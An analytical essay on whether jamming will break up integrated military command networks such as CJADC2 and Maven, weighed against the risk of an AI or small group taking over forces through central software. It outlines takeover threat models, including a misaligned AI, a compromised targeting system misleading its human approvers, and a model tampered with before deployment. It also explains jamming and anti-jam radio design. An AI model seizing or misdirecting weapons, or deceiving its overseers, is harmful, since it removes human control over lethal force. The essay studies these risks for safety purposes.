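# Whether Jamming and Lost Communications Will Break Up Integrated Military Networks, and What That Means for AI Control of Weapons

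## Integrated combat networks and the case for expecting them to break apart

An integrated military network lets the sensors, commanders and weapons of different units and services share data and assign tasks to one another. The United States has been trying to build one for more than two decades, and artificial intelligence now sorts much of the data and proposes many of the targets. Some AI safety researchers worry that whoever controlled the network's central software, or an AI acting on its own within it, could use a large part of a military for their own purposes.

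One reply is that no such centre would survive a real war, because the enemy would jam, hack or destroy the links and break the network into pieces that no single controller could direct. But jamming also supports the more worrying conclusion that armed forces expecting to lose contact with their weapons will buy ones that can fight on their own.

### One service's sensor, another service's missile

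A kill chain is the series of steps from detecting a target to attacking it and checking the result. The US Air Force counts six, which Air & Space Forces Magazine lists as find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Finding means noticing a possible target, fixing means identifying and locating it, and tracking means keeping its position current as it moves. Targeting means choosing a weapon and getting approval to use it. Engaging means firing the weapon, and assessing means checking what it hit.

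*It's About Time* (Benitez, 2017) describes an attempt to kill Saddam Hussein on April 7, 2003. At about 2 p.m., a report placed him in a Baghdad neighbourhood. Commanders rerouted a B-1 bomber at 2:48, and by 3 p.m. the strike had left a large crater at the spot. Hussein survived, which illustrates that even a fast chain from report to strike depends on the quality of the report.

The chains that matter most here cross from one service to another. NAVSEA's *Navy Conducts First Live Fire NIFC-CA Test with F-35* (2016) describes a simple one. On September 12, 2016, at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, a Marine Corps F-35B fighter detected a target over the horizon, where the curve of the earth hides low-flying objects from a ship's radar. The aircraft sent its data by radio, over the Multi-Function Advanced Data Link, to a ground station connected to a launch site on land that stands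 in for a ship. There the Navy's Aegis combat system used the data to engage the target with a Standard Missile 6. Without the radio link, the Navy crew would have had no target data for the missile.

In a July 2021 test that joined more services, soldiers used data from a Marine Corps radar, three Army radars and two Air Force F-35s to shoot down a mock cruise missile with a Patriot interceptor, according to the U.S. Army's *Army announces Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS) Flight Test* (2021). Aviation Week's *F-35 Teams Up With PAC-3 For Cruise Missile Kill* explains that Northrop Grumman, the contractor, had to add a translator between the Navy's communications format and the Army's to bring the Marine radar's data into the Army's network. A second mock missile carried a jammer, as Dahlgren's *In IBCS Test, Patriot, F-35s Intercept Cruise Missile Target* (2021) also mentions. But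 the Army describes that jamming as an attack on radar performance, so the test gives little idea of how the radio links between the units would have performed if attacked.

### From swivel chairs to a combat cloud

Hand-offs like these were exceptions. Each US service traditionally built its own tactical network, and those networks could not exchange data with one another, according to Hoehn (2022) in *Joint All-Domain Command and Control*, a background report for Congress. Analysts in large operations centres bridged the gaps by reading data off one system and typing it into another. *Defense Command and Control*, an April 2025 report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), calls this "swivel chair" analysis.

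Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2) is the Pentagon's concept, dating from 2019, for replacing the manual transfer of data between separate military systems. In 2023 the Pentagon extended it to allies and added "Combined" to the name, making it CJADC2. Officials have compared it with Uber. Uber's algorithm matches a passenger with a driver by factors such as distance and travel time, and JADC2 would match a target with the weapon best placed to attack it, whichever service owned the weapon. Hoehn describes a "cloud-like environment" in which all the services would share surveillance data across many communications networks, and AI would identify targets and recommend weapons.

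Air forces often call this a combat cloud, a shared pool of data that any authorised aircraft, ship or missile battery can add to and draw from. In the 2016 test, engineers had set up one path from one sensor to one launcher in advance. In a combat cloud, software would help to match sensors with launchers and find paths between them during the battle, and would find alternatives if the first choice failed. For this reason, *Battle Networks and the Future Force*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, uses the phrase "kill web" rather than "kill chain". In its hypothetical example, satellites and F-35s both spot an enemy missile launch, the network relays the track by several routes, and operators choose among interceptors on land, at sea and in the air. Meanwhile, other aircraft and satellites hunt for the launcher.

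Most of this remains an aspiration. CJADC2 is a concept for guiding investment, not a single system. Its early slogan was "every sensor-to-every shooter", but a senior Air Force official told GAO that people now largely regard that idea as unrealistic and unhelpful. GAO found that the services and regional commands were pursuing their own projects largely in isolation, with no common framework for measuring progress. An earlier push in the 2000s, called network-centric warfare, went worse, and the Pentagon cancelled or cut back several of its main programmes.

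Integration has moved faster through shared software. Palantir's Maven Smart System combines satellite, drone, radar and intelligence data, identifies possible targets and lets users compare ways to attack them. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports officials' figures of about 50,000 users in January and over 100,000 by September. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, credited the system with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during the war with Iran. It is unclear how much the system contributed to those strikes, and the figure comes from the system's owner. Stanley has also said that Maven replaced "six, eight, ten" separate systems, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026).

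The Army is building its own version, called Next Generation Command and Control, and will extend it to more units, beginning with I Corps (Lawrence, 2026, *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years*). The whole network is built on one company's software platform, Anduril's Lattice. The Army wants the network to speed up decisions and keep working under attack. GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) describes the aim as more adaptive and survivable command and control.

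### Four ways for a link to fall short

Every network of this kind depends on links that an enemy can jam, hack or destroy. Communications under such attack are called contested, and planners describe the results as denied, degraded, intermittent or limited-bandwidth (DDIL). The second half of the CSIS scenario, in which the enemy tries to break the kill web, illustrates all four.

A denied link carries no messages. If an enemy spacecraft destroys the communications satellite that serves a missile battery, and the battery has no other route to headquarters, the two can no longer communicate. A degraded link still carries messages, but they arrive late or with errors. When a jammer adds noise to the radio channel, for example, the track of a fast missile is out of date before the crew can use it.

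An intermittent link works only some of the time. For example, an aircraft at 40,000 feet has a line of sight of roughly 240 miles, so it can relay messages between ships that are out of each other's radio range. If enemy fighters chase it away, the ships lose contact until it returns. A limited-bandwidth link works continuously but carries little data. After a cyberattack on a satellite ground station, a headquarters might fall back on a slow radio that can send coordinates and short text orders but not live video.

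Unless a link is completely denied, it can still carry some messages, and a few seconds of poor connection may be enough to send coordinates and permission to fire. Losing one link also does not necessarily divide a force, because messages may be able to take another route. A network partitions, or splits into parts that cannot exchange messages, only when every route between those parts has failed. CSIS recommends that designers plan for partitions by building networks that break into smaller subnetworks under attack and connect to alternatives when they can.

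### Why a patchwork can be a safeguard

A misaligned AI pursues aims its developers and operators did not intend. How much harm it could do with an army depends on how much of the army it can reach. In a central takeover, a misaligned AI or people using AI seize much of a force through one point of control. *AI-Enabled Coups*, from the research organisation Forethought, deals with takeovers by people, in which a small group hacks or otherwise controls military AI systems. The point of control could be a headquarters, the software that pairs sensors with weapons, an administrator's account with rights over that software, or the server that distributes its updates.

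Separate and incompatible systems hinder such a seizure, although nobody designed them to do so. Before the translator of 2021 existed, the Army's air-defence network could not take in Marine radar data, and an intruder who had captured that network would have had no ready path into the Marines' systems. The intruder would have had to break into those systems separately, facing different software and passwords, and defenders would have had another chance to notice.

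When analysts had to retype target lists from one system into another, they also had a chance to notice corrupted entries. Analysts miss things, and retyping is a poor security measure, but someone who knows the district might at least ask why a hospital is on the list.

CJADC2 and Maven are designed to remove these obstacles because they also slow down legitimate commanders. Some of the officials who spoke to GAO were uneasy about relying on a single software supplier. They were worried about cost and dependence rather than takeover, but the same dependence would make that supplier's software valuable to capture.

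Palantir says that its software makes no lethal decisions and that humans select and approve targets, according to a Reuters report carried in Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026). If such a system were compromised, it would have to work by misleading the people who approve its suggestions. Stanley's figure of 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day, gives a rough idea of their workload.

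### The reply, and the conclusion that competes with it

If incompatible systems limited what one controller could do, and integration removes that limit, then perhaps war would put it back. This is the reply under examination, and it runs in four steps:

1. In a war between capable opponents, the enemy will break the links that hold an integrated network together.
2. Units that lose contact will then decide for themselves.
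3. A central controller, human or AI, will therefore reach only part of the force.
4. So the risk of a central takeover falls.

Credible sources support the expectation that links will break. Hoehn reports that some analysts doubt whether anyone can field a network that connects sensors to shooters securely and reliably amid heavy electronic warfare. CSIS's *Pathways to Implementing Comprehensive and Collaborative JADC2* notes that US forces managed well enough with a "fractured" system in the Middle East because their opponents could do little to disrupt it. China, by contrast, could attack the network's nodes by cyber, electronic and conventional means.

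One basis for the reply's claim that units will decide for themselves is mission command, the practice of giving subordinates a purpose and letting them choose the method. The list of functions required for CJADC2, which the Pentagon settled in October 2024, includes sending out such orders. The last two steps are inferences about what a controller could do with whatever it could still reach.

On the rival view, the links will still break, but machines will make the decisions afterwards. A drone that needs an operator's instructions is useless once a jammer cuts the operator off, so armed forces will give it edge autonomy, the ability to navigate, select targets or replan with its own sensors and computers. As more platforms gain that ability, more of them will be able to use force while nobody can correct or recall them. Jamming would then make weapons more independent of human control,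 whatever its effect on a would-be central controller.

Military planners already want forces that can keep fighting when they lose contact. Mitchell Institute's *Scale Scope Speed Survivability* (2023) urges the US Air Force to buy more F-35 fighters and B-21 bombers because they can complete a kill chain independently when communications are degraded or denied. An F-35 has a pilot, so a person still controls it when it operates independently. The rival conclusion concerns what happens when planners want the same from an aircraft with nobody aboard. A senior official told the conference that Harper covered that the Pentagon wants computing power in containers "at the edge for the warfighter".

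Jamming is one pressure on militaries to hand control to machines. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a former US Army Ranger, argued in an October 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez that competition for speed may be another, though he expects the shift to take decades.

Both conclusions can be true in the same war. If an infantry company and the drones overhead lost their radio links, the company could keep fighting under its captain while the drones kept operating under the control of their software.

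## Three kinds of fragmentation: links, authority and behaviour

A jammer could cut off the infantry company and its drones at the same moment, but only the company has a captain who can decide what to do next. Calling both "fragmented" hides that difference. "Fragmentation" can mean that parts of a force cannot exchange messages (link fragmentation), that separate people hold the right to decide (authority fragmentation), or that the parts' actions vary independently (behavioural fragmentation). The reply to the takeover worry starts from broken links and concludes that there is a limit to what one controller can do, so it has to shift from the first meaning to another.

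Military researchers already separate links from authority. *Mitigation Strategies for Communications Network Discontinuity for C2 in Tactical Environments*, by Chan, Santry and Hawkins, treats a force as two layers, a communications network and the command network that it supports. It describes command by three conditions: how information is spread, who holds which decision rights, and who interacts with whom. It adds that a force may be able to restore command without fully restoring its communications. None of the three conditions covers whether two units would act alike, which matters more when the units run the same software than when they are companies under different captains.

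### A test for each kind

Link fragmentation occurs between two parts of a force when a given message cannot get from one to the other by any route before it stops being useful. Chan and colleagues give the example of a platoon leader who must radio the platoon's position to a commander every minute from an area with patchy reception. If the radio fails, the leader might use another one or pass the position to a unit with better contact. Armies list such alternatives in advance, in order of preference, and the platoon is cut off only when all of them fail.

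Lyle's *Some Fundamental Concepts of C2 in Contested Environments* describes a similar case from 1914. The German commander Helmuth von Moltke's armies had advanced beyond the reach of his telegraph, and a transmitter on the Eiffel Tower disrupted his radio from 150 miles away.

Authority needs a different test, which is to list who may order a particular action, such as firing at a building, and who may stop it. Dividing authority can lengthen either list, with different effects. If any of ten captains may launch a missile alone, an attack can begin in ten places, whereas if all ten must agree, any one of them can prevent it. Only the requirement to agree makes an unauthorised launch harder.

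The right to decide is also of little use without the means to act. Lyle, a US Air Force officer writing about doctrine, distinguishes authority from control for this reason. Headquarters can authorise the leader of a bomber formation to carry on if contact fails. But the bombers may depend on tankers, jamming aircraft and other support that somebody else has to coordinate, and the leader cannot summon that support just because he or she has permission to continue. Ground units usually carry enough supplies to act alone for longer.

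Two parts of a force do not behave independently if a mistake by one, such as attacking an ambulance, gives reason to expect the same mistake from the other in a similar position. Acting alike because of shared circumstances doesn't count. For example, two companies may both open fire because the enemy is shooting at both, which is not a sign of a common fault.

### One kind without the others

Any of the three can occur alone, as these four invented forces show.

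| Force | Links broken? | Authority divided? | Behaviour independent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, and every commander may refuse an order | No | Yes | Only if the commanders check orders in different ways |
| Jammed missile batteries that must await orders | Yes | No | No, since all of them wait |
| Two jammed drones with the same model and one operator | Yes | No | No |
| Connected drones from three makers under one commander | No | No | Largely |

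In the connected force, headquarters could send an attack order to a hundred battalions within seconds, and each commander could stop it in their own battalion. This protection is weaker if all the commanders check the order against the same target database, because one false entry could mislead them all. And if headquarters can send a firing command straight to the launchers, a commander may not learn of the order until the launch, when it is too late to refuse.

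The jammed batteries have the opposite arrangement. Their links are down, but their orders forbid them to fire without permission, so the right to decide stays at headquarters, which can't reach them. Lyle thinks a pause of this kind is sometimes better than pressing on, because speed doesn't help a unit that is going in the wrong direction. But these orders also let an enemy stop any battery from firing by jamming its links. A would-be central controller can't use the jammed batteries either, even though nobody at the batteries has gained any right to decide.

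The two drones can't communicate with each other or their operator. The operator still has the authority to direct both but no way to exercise it. If their model mistakes fire engines for missile launchers, both drones are likely to attack fire engines, because copies of a model share its faults even without a radio link. They would also share any fault that somebody had planted in the model before take-off.

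If three makers build drones with separately written software, a decoy that fools one design may not fool the others. But one commander can still reach and direct every drone, so this variety does more to limit accidents than to limit what the commander can do.

### When a delay amounts to a partition

A messenger on the road could have reduced Moltke's partition to a delay of some hours. Whether that would have helped depends on how soon his armies needed the instructions, so a link that is fast enough for one decision can be too slow for another.

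If a link works for one minute in every hour, a message written at a random moment waits 29 minutes on average and 59 at worst. A reply that isn't ready before the minute ends takes another hour. Nobody could steer a drone towards a moving truck this way. If an operator wants to recall a drone with 40 minutes of fuel left, there is about a one-in-three chance that the fuel will run out before the link returns, in which case the delay has the same effect as a partition.

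A link that works for one minute every hour is enough for tasks that don't need a quick response. Even a radio that sends only 2,400 bits a second could transmit about 3,000 words of text in that minute, enough to tell a hundred drones which targets to attack at six o'clock. A controller who can plan hours ahead therefore loses little, while anyone trying to stop the attack after it starts may have to wait most of an hour for the next connection. Intermittent jamming could thus hinder the people trying to correct a takeover more than it hinders the takeover.

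A unit that has just lost contact can't tell which situation it is in. Chan and colleagues report that soldiers often don't notice that their communications are impaired. Once they do, they have to judge whether the cause is temporary, such as jamming that a change of frequency might evade, or lasting, such as destroyed equipment. In a short outage, it may be best to carry on without the link until it returns.

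One practical answer is to let a unit decide for itself after a set period of silence. On the hourly link, a two-hour limit would never expire, so authority would stay at headquarters. With a 30-minute limit, authority would pass to the unit and back every hour. Headquarters might also issue an order at minute 20 that reaches the unit at minute 59, after the unit has already done something else.

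When the two sides reconnect, they may hold conflicting records of where everyone is. Chan and colleagues stress that both sides need accurate timestamps to reconstruct the order of events. They also recommend sending the most important data first, in case the link fails again. A long partition could also make software behave less alike if each unit retrained its own model on local data, but models that nobody updates would stay identical however long the partition lasted.

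### The warning about a school in Minab

Separate systems can obstruct a warning as much as an intruder. On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times.

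The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. By 2017, walls separated it from the base, and a 2018 satellite image shows a soccer pitch and painted walls. Bloomberg reported in June that an intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site and noted them in a digital tool that was not connected to the official target-development database, and that the remarks never reached commanders. This account, in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), relies on unnamed people familiar with the matter, one of whom dated the remarks to 2019. CNN's reporting, as relayed in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, cites a source who said much the same about a separate surveillance tool. It is unclear whether the two outlets relied on different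 people.

The tool and the database could not exchange messages, and although a person could have copied the remark from one to the other, nobody did. The database dates from the 1980s and often depends on manual entry, and its replacement is years behind schedule. According to Bloomberg's sources, at least two systems in which analysts record remarks on imagery have historically not been connected to the database.

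A connection might have saved the school. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that, according to military experts, a target identified as a school would have come off the list. But the missing connection was one of several problems in what officials described to Bloomberg as a "cascade of preventable failures". Reviewers looked at the building several more times after 2019, but nobody updated the database. The demand for an overwhelming first day left less time to finalise targets. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismantled most of the Pentagon's units for preventing civilian harm, and the team at US Central Command, which ran the operation, had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from these units reviewed the site.

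Some of the command's staff also expected Palantir's Maven software to flag stale information. The company told Bloomberg that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The Pentagon has not published its findings. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* cites sources who said officials intended to withhold them until after the elections at the earliest. Until the findings are published, the unlinked tool is best treated as a reported contributing cause.

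Divided authority didn't prevent the strike on the school either. Intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers, commanders and launch crews have traditionally all helped approve a target, so in principle several people could have objected. But The New York Times (2026) reported in March that, according to preliminary findings, officers had created the strike coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. If the later reviewers trusted the same data, as seems likely, their checks were much less independent than one would expect from so many people.

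Connecting more systems is the obvious remedy, but links can spread errors as easily as warnings. Since the strike, Palantir has added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg, and these have already caught some anomalies. In another incident, reported by Business Today citing CNN, an analyst's AI chatbot produced a false claim that a Chinese cargo ship was carrying nuclear weapons components. The analyst used AI again to turn the claim into a standard briefing, and commanders authorised an armed boarding before a last-minute intervention stopped it.

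Even so, the case for connecting the Minab analyst's tool to the target database doesn't justify connecting everything to one controller. A link could let any analyst attach a warning to a target without letting someone who broke into the tool add targets or order strikes. An intruder's false warnings would delay or prevent some legitimate strikes, but that is less dangerous than false orders.

### Which kind each step of the reply needs

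The reply begins with the claim that an enemy will break the network's links. This concerns only link fragmentation, and radio engineering and combat evidence can settle it. The later steps, however, require breaks that last longer than the important decisions can wait. A network that reconnects for a minute every hour is badly degraded, but a patient controller could still run it.

The claim that units will decide for themselves once they lose contact requires authority fragmentation. Jamming can't give local commanders the right to act. Somebody must have granted it, and the commanders must have the fuel, weapons and information to use it. An uncrewed platform adds a further difficulty, because its software may select a target without anyone there having decided anything.

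The third step, that a central controller will reach only part of the force, depends mainly on link fragmentation that lasts. It doesn't strictly need the second step, because a battery that stops and waits is also out of the controller's reach. But it assumes that the controller has to send orders during the fighting, and someone who tampered with the drones' shared model before the war would already have reached all of them.

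So fragmentation reduces the risk of a central takeover only if it extends to behaviour, meaning that the parts that lose contact don't all go on to do what the controller wanted. They might all do so because they share a model or because they received orders before the links failed. Where people still control the weapons, their authority to refuse can help prevent this, provided they don't all rely on the same corrupted information.

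## How jamming breaks a radio link and how tactical data links resist

Jamming can leave a receiver unable to pick a message out of the noise, but it doesn't stop the transmitter from sending. A jammer close to a drone can therefore block the operator's orders while the drone's video still gets through, and a jammer close to the operator's antenna can block the video while orders still reach the drone. *Jamming Efficacy of Communications Links* (Warrington, 2022) ranks blocking one direction as the jammer's second-best result, after blocking both.

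Whether a message gets through depends on the jamming-to-signal ratio, which is the power of the jamming divided by the power of the wanted signal, both measured at the receiver. Engineers usually give the ratio in decibels (dB), where 3 dB means about double, 10 dB ten times and 20 dB a hundred times. At 0 dB the two are equally strong. Jamming usually has little effect on a simple radio below 0 dB, while a well-protected radio can keep working when the jamming is thousands of times stronger than the signal.

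### Power, distance and direction

In free space, with nothing in the way and no reflections, radio power falls with the square of the distance. The formula in U.S. Air Force Academy's *Electronic Warfare*, a set of lecture slides, then gives the ratio as:

$$\frac{J}{S} = \frac{P_J G_J}{P_T G_T}\left(\frac{R_T}{R_J}\right)^2$$

Here $P_J$ and $P_T$ are the powers of the jammer and the wanted transmitter, and $R_J$ and $R_T$ are their distances from the receiver. The antenna gains, $G_J$ and $G_T$, measure how strongly each antenna concentrates its power towards the receiver. Doubling the jammer's power doubles the ratio, but halving its distance quadruples the ratio.

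In the slides' worked exercise, a 1 kW radio with an antenna gain of 3 sends data to a missile system 80 km away. An aircraft tries to jam the link with 2 kW and a gain of 20. The receiver needs a signal more than 6% as strong as the jamming. If the aircraft were also 80 km away, the signal would be 7.5% as strong as the jamming, and the link would barely work. To break the link, the aircraft has to come within about 72 km of the receiver.

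The formula assumes that the receiver's antenna picks up signals equally well from the transmitter's direction and the jammer's. If the antenna instead points at the transmitter and picks up only a hundredth as much power from the jammer's direction, the ratio falls by 20 dB, and the jammer has to move in to a tenth of the distance to make up for it.

Distance matters even more near the ground, where reflections can make a transmission weaken with the fourth power of the distance. In Warrington's example, a 5-watt radio transmits to a receiver 3 km away, while an 8-watt jammer with a higher antenna transmits from 4 km. The jamming arrives about twice as strong as the signal. If the radios move to 2.5 km apart, the signal matches the jamming, and at shorter distances it "burns through". If the jammer advances to 3 km, the radios have to be 1.9 km apart for the signal to match the jamming.

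Two units could therefore regain contact by moving a few hundred metres. Warrington warns that a jamming crew might not realise this and could wrongly report to its commander that an enemy link is down.

### Hopping, spreading and correcting errors

The main defence against jamming is spread spectrum, which means using much more of the radio spectrum than the message needs. An enemy then has to fill all of that spectrum with noise to be sure of jamming the message.

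One way to resist jamming is frequency hopping. The transmitter and receiver switch channels together in a sequence that looks random to anyone without their shared key. A jammer that stays on one channel hits only an occasional hop. If it covers every channel, it has to divide its power among them, and *Convolution Attack on Frequency-Hopping by Full-Duplex Radios* (2019) explains that the noise on each may then be too weak to do much harm. But the number of channels is limited, and *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) points out that a jammer can improve its chances by covering many of them.

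In direct-sequence spreading, the transmitter multiplies the message by a much faster code, which spreads the message's power across a wide band. The receiver multiplies everything it picks up by the same code. This returns the message to a narrow band but spreads the jamming out, so a filter can remove most of the jamming. The method also helps conceal the transmitter, because it can push the signal's power at each frequency below the background noise, according to *Hiding Information in Noise* (2015).

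A longer code gives more protection when jamming gets stronger, but it lowers the data rate, according to *Low Earth Orbit Satellite Security and Reliability* (2022), a survey of satellite communications.

Engineers measure the protection as processing gain, which is how much the signal-to-jamming ratio improves between the receiver's input and the point where the receiver decides whether each bit is a 0 or a 1. Ideally, this equals the spread bandwidth divided by the data rate. For example, a radio that sends 1,000 bits a second across 10 MHz has a processing gain of 10,000, or 40 dB.

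Campbell, Palo and Poole (1980) show in *A Data Link Design with a Variable Data Rate* how a radio can build up this gain in stages. They designed a link at MITRE, a US research organisation, for unmanned aircraft and guided weapons. Hopping across 64 channels contributes 18 dB. A 128-element code in each pulse adds 21 dB, and sending the pulse in only one of every 128 time slots, which the enemy can't predict, adds another 21 dB. The total is 60 dB, so the receiver can in principle work with jamming about a million times stronger than it could otherwise tolerate.

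A jammer can do more damage by concentrating its power on part of the band or in short bursts than by spreading its noise evenly, because it can then destroy some bits completely and leave the rest alone. Campbell and colleagues estimate that these tactics can give the jammer an advantage of tens of decibels if the radio has no error correction, but that even a modestly powerful error-correcting code can remove nearly all of it.

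Such codes add redundant symbols. Link 16, NATO's main tactical data link, encodes its data in blocks of 31 symbols that each carry only 15 symbols' worth of message, and the receiver can correct up to eight wrong symbols per block. If a jammer ruined one symbol in five, about six in each block would be wrong and the receiver could usually recover the whole message. The radio also shuffles symbols from different blocks before sending them, so that a single burst of jamming doesn't destroy too much of one block.

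### Following the signal or finding the transmitter

A follower jammer listens for each hop and then transmits on the same frequency, instead of covering every channel. Warrington distinguishes ordinary reactive jammers, which transmit as soon as they sense a target signal, from cognitive jammers, which use machine learning to improve their reactions.

A follower jammer has to reach the receiver with its signal before the pulse it is jamming ends. Each pulse in the MITRE design lasts roughly 10 microseconds, and radio waves travel about 3 km in that time. If the path from the transmitter to the jammer and on to the receiver is more than 3 km longer than the direct path, the jamming arrives too late, however fast the jammer's electronics are. A jammer near the line between the two radios avoids this limit because its path is only slightly longer than the direct one.

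Radios that hop more slowly are much easier to follow. SINCGARS, a US military radio, hops 111 times a second, according to the Academy's slides. It stays on each frequency for about 9 milliseconds, long enough for radio waves to travel 2,700 km. Distance therefore does practically nothing to protect it, and resisting jamming depends on the enemy failing to find the new frequency in time.

A jammer would do even better if it could predict the hops. Hughes (2026) reports in *Keeping the link* that modern jammers can map and follow hopping patterns, but he works for Doodle Labs, which sells more adaptable radios, and he offers no test results. The claim is plausible for cheap radios that repeat a simple pattern. A well-designed military radio, however, derives its pattern from a secret key, so watching past hops shouldn't reveal the next ones.

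An enemy may also prefer to locate the transmitter and attack it. Transmitting at higher power helps a message get through jamming but makes the radio easier to find. Military Embedded Systems' *Resilient tactical communications for air and missile defense in contested environments* (2026), by an executive at the defence supplier Cubic, adds that jamming often forces units to switch to less secure radios that leave them easier to detect. Some units may therefore choose to stay silent even though their links still work.

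### How Link 16 shares time and frequencies

Link 16 combines hopping, spreading and error correction in a network that many aircraft, ships and ground units can share. It divides time into 12-second frames of 1,536 slots each, according to the Air Land Sea Application Center's *Introduction to Tactical Digital Information Link J and Quick Reference Guide* (2000), an official manual for the US services. Planners assign every participant its own slots in advance. A fighter might use one slot to report its position, while a command aircraft uses others to send the fighter a target.

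During a time slot, a Link 16 transmitter hops among 51 frequencies between 960 and 1,215 MHz, 77,000 times a second. A follower jammer therefore has only about 13 microseconds to find and jam each hop. Link 16 also turns each group of five bits into a 32-element code (Koromilas, 2009, *Performance Analysis of the Link-16/JTIDS Waveform with Concatenated Coding*). If a jammer spread its power evenly over all 51 frequencies, the hopping would weaken its effect about 51-fold and the code about another sixfold, or roughly 25 dB in total before error correction.

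Link 16 has no hub for an enemy to destroy. Its time slots are fixed in advance, and the other participants can carry on when one disappears, whereas the older Link 11 stopped working if its control station failed. One Link 16 unit supplies the reference time. According to the manual, an established network can run for hours without that unit, but new participants need it to join.

Link 16 needs a line of sight, so hills and the curve of the earth can block it even when nobody is jamming. Other participants can relay messages around the obstruction, but each relay has to retransmit in an assigned slot, which uses up capacity.

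Link 16 has little capacity to spare. *Tactical Digital Information Link-Technical Advice and Lexicon for Enabling Simulation (TADIL-TALES)* (Sorroche, 2005) gives the standard maximum for one net as 1,536 words a second at 75 bits each, or about 115,000 bits a second. A single 5 Mbit/s video stream would need about 43 times as much. An enhanced mode can exceed the limit, and separate groups can use different hopping patterns at the same time. Even so, Koromilas describes Link 16 as poorly suited to imagery and live video, and better suited to tracks, command and weapons guidance.

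A commander using Link 16 can therefore tell a distant aircraft what to attack but generally can't see what its crew or sensors see.

### Narrow beams and automatic changes of band

The F-35's Multifunction Advanced Data Link (MADL), which carried the target data in the 2016 missile test at White Sands, transmits in a narrow beam. Shephard Media's *MADL becomes a universal translator* explains that the link operates at 12 to 18 GHz, where a small antenna can form such a beam and point it at the receiving aircraft. An enemy outside the beam is less likely to pick up the transmission. If the receiving antenna's beam is equally narrow, a jammer off to the side also loses much of its effect.

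The US Air Force describes MADL as a high-data-rate link for high-threat environments. *Multiple F-35s take to the skies to test communication data links* (Thuloweit, 2016) reports trials with four and six aircraft, which checked among other things that data could pass between separate flight groups. But aiming a beam requires each aircraft to know where its partner is, and a beam aimed at one aircraft can't serve another in a different direction. Few other platforms have MADL equipment. *Crafting 21st Century Integrated Air-Enabled Combat Capability* (SLDinfo) cites Northrop Grumman staff as saying that MADL grew out of the F-22's data link, which was designed to connect F-22s with one another.

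Stealth aircraft thus get a link that is hard to detect, but it connects a smaller group than Link 16 does. To pass target data to an older ship or missile battery, that group needs a gateway, which may use a link that is easier to jam.

Newer terminals combine several networks in one box. The Cubic executive says that MIDS-JTRS, a family of military radios, carries Link 16 alongside other data channels. A platform could then use a fast link for sensor data when conditions are good and keep Link 16 for essential messages.

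Some radio makers are also automating the switch between frequency bands. In Military Embedded Systems' *From single-band fragility to adaptive spectrum control* (2026), the co-head of Doodle Labs argues that having several bands isn't enough, because conditions can change in less than a second, faster than an operator can retune. The radio has to detect the interference and switch bands without making its neighbours rejoin the network. An enemy would then have to jam several bands or keep finding the one in use. The argument is reasonable, but the article gives no measurements of how well such radios perform against a capable jammer.

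Cheap drones often lack even the older protections. Hughes reports that many still carry basic commercial radios, because operators buy the drones in large numbers and accept that some will lose contact. Cost was already an obstacle in 1980, when Campbell and colleagues estimated that parts for the expendable end of their link would cost nearly $10,000 per vehicle, even in an order of 10,000.

### Why an order can get through when video can't

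Orders need far less data than video. Campbell and colleagues put control of a remotely piloted aircraft at 50 to 1,000 bits a second and compressed video at 50,000 to 1 million. Sharper modern video might use 5 million. If orders and video are spread over the same bandwidth, the orders get much more processing gain.

Take an order sent at 100 bits a second and video sent at 5 Mbit/s, both spread over a bandwidth $W$:

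$$\frac{W/100}{W/5{,}000{,}000} = 50{,}000$$

The bandwidth cancels out. The order can tolerate 50,000 times as much jamming power as the video, or 47 dB more. Since power in free space falls with the square of the distance, a jammer of fixed power would have to come $\sqrt{50{,}000}$, or about 224, times closer to stop the order than it would to stop the video.

The next table applies this to the 800 MHz of the MITRE design. It shows how close a jammer would have to be to stop slower traffic if it could stop the 5 Mbit/s video from at most 100 km away.

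| Traffic | Data rate | Ideal processing gain | Jammer must come within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp video | 5 Mbit/s | 22 dB | 100 km |
| Compressed video | 1 Mbit/s | 29 dB | 45 km |
| Heavily compressed video | 50 kbit/s | 42 dB | 10 km |
| Fast control data | 1,000 bit/s | 59 dB | 1.4 km |
| Slow order | 100 bit/s | 69 dB | 450 m |

These ideal figures assume that both kinds of traffic use the same transmitting power, antennas and distances, and need the same signal energy per bit relative to the noise. They also assume that jamming is the only important source of noise, and that the jammer has a fixed average power and must spread it evenly over the whole band. Near the ground, with power falling as the fourth power of distance, the jammer would have to come only about 15 times closer instead of 224. A very close jammer might also overload the receiver's electronics before the processing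 could help.

Real equipment loses some of the gain too. The MITRE design slows the data down by repeating pulses, which the receiver adds up. Adding 16 pulses should in theory improve the signal by 12 dB, but Campbell and colleagues expected about 10 dB.

The choice of data rates matters more than these losses. If an operator could make do with heavily compressed video at 50,000 bits a second, and the control data needed 1,000, the control data's advantage would shrink from a factor of 50,000 to 50. A jammer would then have to come only about seven times closer to stop the control data than to stop the video.

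Orders and video usually travel in opposite directions. If the jammer is 1 km from the drone and 100 km from the operator's antenna, the jamming is 10,000 times stronger at the drone, where the orders arrive. This cancels 40 dB of the orders' 47 dB advantage. But a ground station can usually have a stronger transmitter and a larger antenna than an expendable drone, which strengthens the orders' signal.

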